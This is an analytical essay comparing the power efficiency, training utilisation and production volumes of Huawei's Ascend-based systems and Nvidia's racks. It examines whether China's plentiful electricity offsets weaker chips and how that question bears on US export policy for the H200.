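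If the H100 draws the same power when serving DeepSeek-R1, it uses about 0.82 joules per output token. The Huawei chip uses about 0.75 joules, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 1.46 kW per chip, which may leave out the building's cooling. The two are also close at peak BF16 compute, where the H100 needs about 1.8 W per TFLOPS and the Huawei chip 1.87 W. The CloudMatrix 384 therefore looks about as energy-efficient as Nvidia's previous generation, which is consistent with it needing 2.3 times as much power per TFLOPS as the GB200.

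A proper test would run the same model on both companies' chips and measure the power used. In June 2026, Shan and colleagues said they planned a like-for-like speed comparison of Huawei's chips with Nvidia's H200 and B200. Such a comparison can quickly become outdated. In their existing results, B200 chips produced about 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt when DeepSeek V4 came out and nearly 500,000 six weeks later, entirely because of better software.

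### Utilisation in training

Nvidia's rack also had trouble turning peak compute into finished work. In August 2025, four months after SemiAnalysis published its comparison, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72. The copper connections at the back of the rack were unreliable even after long testing, and operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. A copper cable is more reliable than an optical one, but a rack with thousands of copper connections can still fail often. Patel and Nishball expected considerable improvement by the end of that year.

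Huawei's Ascend chips also had early problems with training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on them, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports a later and much better result. The team used a CloudMatrix 384 system for post-training (further training of a model that already works) of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The run used 11.67% of the chips' peak compute with publicly available software settings. The team then raised utilisation to 34.22% by dividing the work differently, moving some data to the host processors' memory and rewriting slow pieces of code. China Research Collective, which had reported a figure above 30% in June, names Huawei as a member of the team, so the test was not independent.

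The paper also reports mixed results for the network. In the run the team analysed, communication took 52% of the chips' working time. Expert traffic made up only 14.5% of that, which the paper attributes to the fast links. Most of the rest came from splitting calculations and layers between dies. Each die has only 64 GB of memory, so the original settings had to split large matrices four ways, which created more traffic.

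Huawei's lead depends on how much of the machine's compute its software can use. At 34.22% utilisation, a 300 PFLOPS machine does about 103 PFLOPS of useful work, and an NVL72 would need 57% utilisation to match it. Patel and Nishball measured up to about 54% on H100s, using dense models, which are easier to run efficiently than mixtures of experts. One CloudMatrix 384 may therefore still do more training work than one NVL72, though it uses about four times the power. At Huawei's original 11.67% utilisation, an NVL72 would have needed only 19% to match it. Huawei loses its BF16 lead when its utilisation falls below 60% of Nvidia's.

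### The 2026 machines

The choice of unit matters even more when comparing Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. The full Atlas design has 128 cabinets of 64 chips each. Huawei rates each cabinet at 114.1 PFLOPS in a 4-bit format, with a 100 kW power supply. Nvidia gives a maximum design power of 227 kW for a Vera Rubin rack. Andy Sun's online table of Nvidia chips, last updated in October 2025, lists each Rubin chip at 35 PFLOPS in 4-bit training and 50 in inference. The comparison below uses the lower figure.

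| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Huawei as a multiple of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 | 72 | 114 |
| 4-bit compute | 14,600 PFLOPS | 2,520 PFLOPS | 5.8 |
| Rated power | 12,800 kW | 227 kW | 56 |
| Power per unit of compute | 0.88 W per TFLOPS | 0.09 W per TFLOPS | 9.7 |

Huawei's lead per system grows to 5.8 times, or 4.1 times with Nvidia's inference rating, but only because the system is so large. The 1,024-chip version that Huawei has shown would have about 1,830 PFLOPS, less than a single Vera Rubin rack. The chips in the full version are also less tightly connected than those in the CloudMatrix 384. Epoch AI notes that the full version's network can't give thousands of chips full bandwidth to one another at the same time, so speed depends on where the chips are in the system.

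Nvidia's compute per watt is about ten times Huawei's, or 14 times with the inference rating. The fair comparison for 2025 is at 4-bit precision, where Nvidia led by 4.8 times, so the gap has at least doubled since then. Both power figures are rated, not measured, and Huawei's excludes any separate switch cabinets.

Nvidia's progress explains most of the change, because Huawei's power per unit of 4-bit compute has fallen only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.88 W per TFLOPS. Huawei's 8-bit efficiency may have worsened, since its new chip delivers about 920 TFLOPS, compared with roughly 1,500 for the 910C, at a similar rated power. Epoch AI points out that Huawei made the dies about 40% smaller, probably because small dies are easier to manufacture without defects.

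## Whether plentiful electricity makes up for weaker chips

Huawei's higher power use is a serious handicap only where electricity is scarce or expensive. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips and not of power:

1. China adds generating capacity quickly, so its data centres can get the electricity they need.
2. Export controls keep the best chips from its AI developers, who therefore run out of chips before they run out of power.
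3. It pays them to spend extra power on a larger number of weaker chips.

Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia's better efficiency hardly matters to Chinese companies, because they cannot buy the GB200 NVL72. If they turned down less efficient systems, they would have less computing power.

The objection is that China is short of chips, and making up for weaker chips takes more of them as well as more electricity. Cheap power lets China run every chip it has, but doesn't increase the supply. Huawei needs 384 chips, with 768 dies and 3,072 stacks of HBM, to reach 300 PFLOPS. Nvidia could reach the same figure with 120 Blackwell chips, which contain 240 dies and 960 stacks.

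### How much electricity China has

Patel and colleagues' main evidence is that China had added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid contains. China has since added capacity faster. The table compares official Chinese figures for the end of 2025, from Porylo's *China Installed Power Capacity Up 16% Y/Y In 2025*, with US figures from *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The US additions come from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), and China's electricity use comes from S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026).

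| | China | United States | China as a multiple of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity, end of 2025 | 3,890 GW | 1,281 GW | 3.0 |
| Capacity added in 2025 | about 540 GW | 53 GW | 10 |
| Electricity in 2025 | 10,368 TWh used | 4,522 TWh generated | 2.3 |

China had 4,160 GW of installed generating capacity at the end of October 2026, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). It had added about 270 GW in ten months, while US developers planned to add a record 86 GW in the whole year. Since the start of 2025, China has added about 810 GW, equal to nearly two thirds of total US generating capacity.

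Capacity figures somewhat overstate China's advantage, because solar and wind make up about half of its total and produce only when the weather allows. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that the average Chinese plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output from January to October, about a third of the time and 214 hours less than a year earlier. Capacity grew by 11% but running hours fell by 8%, so output grew by only about 2%. Some of the decline in hours comes from the growing share of solar, and some may come from plants standing idle, which would mean China has power to spare. The last row of the table is the safest comparison, and China's lead there is still more than twofold.

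Data centres take little of this electricity. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives estimates of 0.9% to 2.7% for their share of national use, and cites an International Energy Agency figure of 3% for their share of the growth in demand since 2022. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030. Each Huawei chip draws about 1.5 kW, including its share of the rest of the system, so 400 GW would run about 275 million chips.

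A national surplus doesn't guarantee that a particular data centre can get power. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Chinese technology companies were struggling to power their new AI data centres, and that new policies might help by letting them count renewable power generated off site. But the problem is location and regulation, and China has a lot of generating capacity to help solve it.

### What the extra power costs

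At SemiAnalysis's power figures, the cost of Huawei's inefficiency for one system is:

- Extra power for 300 PFLOPS: 559 kW for Huawei − 241 kW for Nvidia = 318 kW
- Extra electricity over a year: 318 kW × 8,760 hours = 2.8 GWh
- Cost at $56 per MWh: about $156,000

The $56 figure comes from Tom's Hardware and applies to some Chinese regions in 2025. The calculation assumes the machines run at full load all year and excludes the building's cooling. If cooling added 30% for both systems, the difference would be about $203,000.

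The machine reportedly costs about $8 million. TrendForce, a market research firm, took that price from the site Igor's Lab, which cites the Financial Times. If the price is right, the extra electricity costs about 2% of the purchase price each year, or 10% over five years.

The answer depends on the price of electricity, and published prices differ widely. Caixin Global puts subsidised electricity in western and northern regions at 0.35 to 0.36 yuan per kWh, against more than 0.6 yuan elsewhere. Fudzilla, citing a Financial Times report, gives about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) for subsidised data centres and 9.1 cents for the US average. Fortune gives five cents in the western provinces and 25 cents in Beijing and Shanghai. The 25-cent figure is hard to reconcile with Caixin's and is best treated as an upper limit.

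| Price per MWh | Where it applies | Extra cost per system per year | Share of an $8 million price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $56 | Cheaper Chinese regions (Tom's Hardware) | $156,000 | 2% |
| $84 | Other Chinese regions, at 0.6 yuan per kWh (Caixin Global) | $234,000 | 3% |
| $91 | US average (Fudzilla) | $254,000 | 3% |
| $250 | Beijing and Shanghai (Fortune) | $696,000 | 9% |

Cheap power also offsets part of the cost of Huawei's lower efficiency. A Huawei system uses 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia racks with the same compute. At $56 per MWh, that electricity costs about $274,000 a year, 1.4 times the roughly $192,000 it would cost to run the Nvidia racks at the US average price.

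### Complaints and subsidies

Even if the penalty is only a few per cent a year, several Chinese companies have complained to regulators about the power consumption of domestic chips, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded by cutting the electricity bills of some of the largest data centres by up to half, according to The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development*, which summarises the Financial Times report. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) adds that the cuts apply to data centres that use domestic chips.

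A price of $56 per MWh may understate the real cost of the electricity, because it is almost exactly the subsidised price that Fudzilla reports. If a subsidy has halved the bill, the full price is $112 per MWh and the extra electricity costs $312,000 a year, or 4% of the purchase price. Local governments would then be paying part of the cost of weak chips, and they may stop. Caixin Global reports that Inner Mongolia withdrew an earlier round of electricity subsidies in 2022.

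Still, the complaints don't show that power limits how much computing Chinese companies can do. The companies had been using Nvidia chips, some of which Beijing banned in September 2025, according to Semafor. A company that has to switch to a less efficient chip will object to the higher electricity bill even if it can easily pay it. Wccftech, also citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese chips are 30 to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, a cut-down chip for the Chinese market. The comparison is probably based on tokens per unit of energy rather than peak compute, because the H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of Nvidia's H200.

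Huawei itself now advertises efficiency. In September 2026 it launched a data-centre power system along with a new measure of performance, "tokens per watt" (Constantin, 2026, *Huawei wants your AI data centre to prop up the grid*). This is weak evidence about costs in China, since the division behind the launch sells power equipment and any efficiency measure helps its sales. The launch does point to a different problem, which is that a large AI site's power draw rises and falls quickly as jobs start and stop. The head of the Chinese data-centre operator VNET warned that these swings can cut a site off from the grid. Inefficient chips make the swings larger for the same amount of computing.

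### The supply of chips and memory

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the early 910C dies. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei got round US sanctions by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. These yielded 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the older, single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C. If every one of those 910Cs went into a CloudMatrix 384, the result would be:

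- Systems: 1,050,000 ÷ 384 = about 2,700
- Power: 2,700 × 559 kW = about 1.5 GW
- Electricity over a year: about 13 TWh, or 0.13% of China's use in 2025

China added an average of about 1.5 GW of generating capacity a day in 2025, so powering all the TSMC dies Huawei has for its best chip would not noticeably affect the national grid.

Memory became the tighter limit on Huawei's output. Chinese companies had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, most of them from Samsung, which shipped seven million in the month between the announcement of US controls and their enforcement. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, and that it could have made more with more HBM. They expected the foreign stock to run out by the end of that year. For 2026, they forecast about two million stacks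 from CXMT, China's main memory maker, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which would fill 650 to 780 CloudMatrix systems. They thought Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs with unlimited HBM, because the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have enough capacity for the dies.

Two later estimates compare Huawei's total output with Nvidia's. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire multiplies the number of chips by the processing power of each. The median case follows the higher public estimates of Huawei's output, and the aggressive case doubles them. In both cases, Nvidia's output grows by 50% a year. Epoch AI instead estimated how many chips Huawei's sources of memory could support in 2026.

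| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, McGuire's median case | 0.4 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, McGuire's aggressive case | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei chips, Epoch AI | 0.8 million | 1.5 million | – |
| Nvidia chips, McGuire | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, McGuire's aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |
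| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, Epoch AI | – | under 4% | – |

In McGuire's median case, Huawei's share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. The share falls even as Huawei makes more chips, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. The aggressive case, with 800,000 chips, looks more accurate for 2025. SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months before McGuire, and Epoch AI later arrived at it too, although McGuire calls it double the highest public estimate.

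Epoch AI calculated its 2026 figure by converting both companies' output into equivalents of Nvidia's older H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal about 23 million. Huawei's share is 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. These figures measure peak performance, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real share is probably lower because its software is less mature. They also exclude any benefit from Huawei's larger scale-up domain, but no plausible networking gain would close a 25-fold gap.

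Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM or on slower memory. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

### How many systems Huawei has deployed

Huawei had sold just over ten CloudMatrix 384 systems by the end of April 2025, according to *Huawei delivers advanced AI chip cluster to China clients after Nvidia curbs* (2025), an Investing.com summary of a Financial Times report. Huawei reported more than 300 that September and more than 1,000 a year later. TechNode applies the last figure to the 910C alone, while 董 and 白 apply it to the whole Ascend series, including systems with the newer 950 chip.

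If all 1,000 are full CloudMatrix 384s, they contain 384,000 chips and draw about 560 MW. SemiAnalysis estimated 653,000 910Cs for 2025 alone, so many of the chips must have gone into smaller servers or still been waiting for a buyer or a data centre. McGuire's aggressive case allows for fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks. The Nvidia figure is too high because it is McGuire's estimate of Nvidia's entire output divided by 72, and that output includes older models that don't go into such racks, but even half as many racks would be 30 times Huawei's total.

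### Whether Chinese output could catch up

The best reply to these estimates is that forecasts of Chinese production have often been too low. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected that Huawei could not make one million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million, and the Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects the same number. The higher figure is possible partly because Huawei designed a version of its 950 chip, the 950PR, that needs no HBM. The 950PR accounts for half of the 1.5 million.

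The 950PR, which uses this workaround, has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, so Huawei aims it at processing prompts rather than generating answers. Chips with HBM still number only about 750,000, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's prediction.

Chinese HBM production is also growing fast. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM then shrinks from 73 times to 11. But its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from about three times to nine, so its overall compute advantage over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM only halves, from about 200 times to about 100.

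Epoch AI also tried a very optimistic case for 2030, in which China's HBM production capacity is 18 times its level at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, which is still only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. If those chips were no more efficient than the 910C, running a year's output would take 22 to 33 GW. That is less than a tenth of the spare capacity that Goldman Sachs forecasts for China in 2030, so chips would remain the limit even under these assumptions.

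Patel and colleagues are therefore right that power is not what holds China back. But plentiful electricity makes up for weaker chips only within a single machine, where Huawei can add chips until their total compute exceeds Nvidia's. Across the country, the supply of chips and memory is still a limit, because each machine uses some that other Chinese data centres then go without.

### The H200 decision

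This disagreement about Huawei's strength soon affected US policy. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for export there. McGuire attributes the decision partly to fear that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, though not to the CloudMatrix 384 in particular. If Chinese companies can get comparable machines at home, export controls reduce Nvidia's sales and give Huawei customers without holding back Chinese AI.

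McGuire answers that Huawei is falling behind and that its shortage of chips shows the controls are working. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. That is also more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, since the H200 has about the same peak compute as the H100. China's plentiful electricity strengthens this objection, because McGuire counts power generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the US, which leaves advanced chips as the main thing it lacks.

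Washington's approval did not lead to quick deliveries. According to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report published on or before 1 May 2026, H200 shipments had not cleared customs, while orders for Huawei's chips were rising. Beijing has its own reasons to keep foreign AI chips out, and had already barred them from new state-funded data centres. McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get access to better chips.
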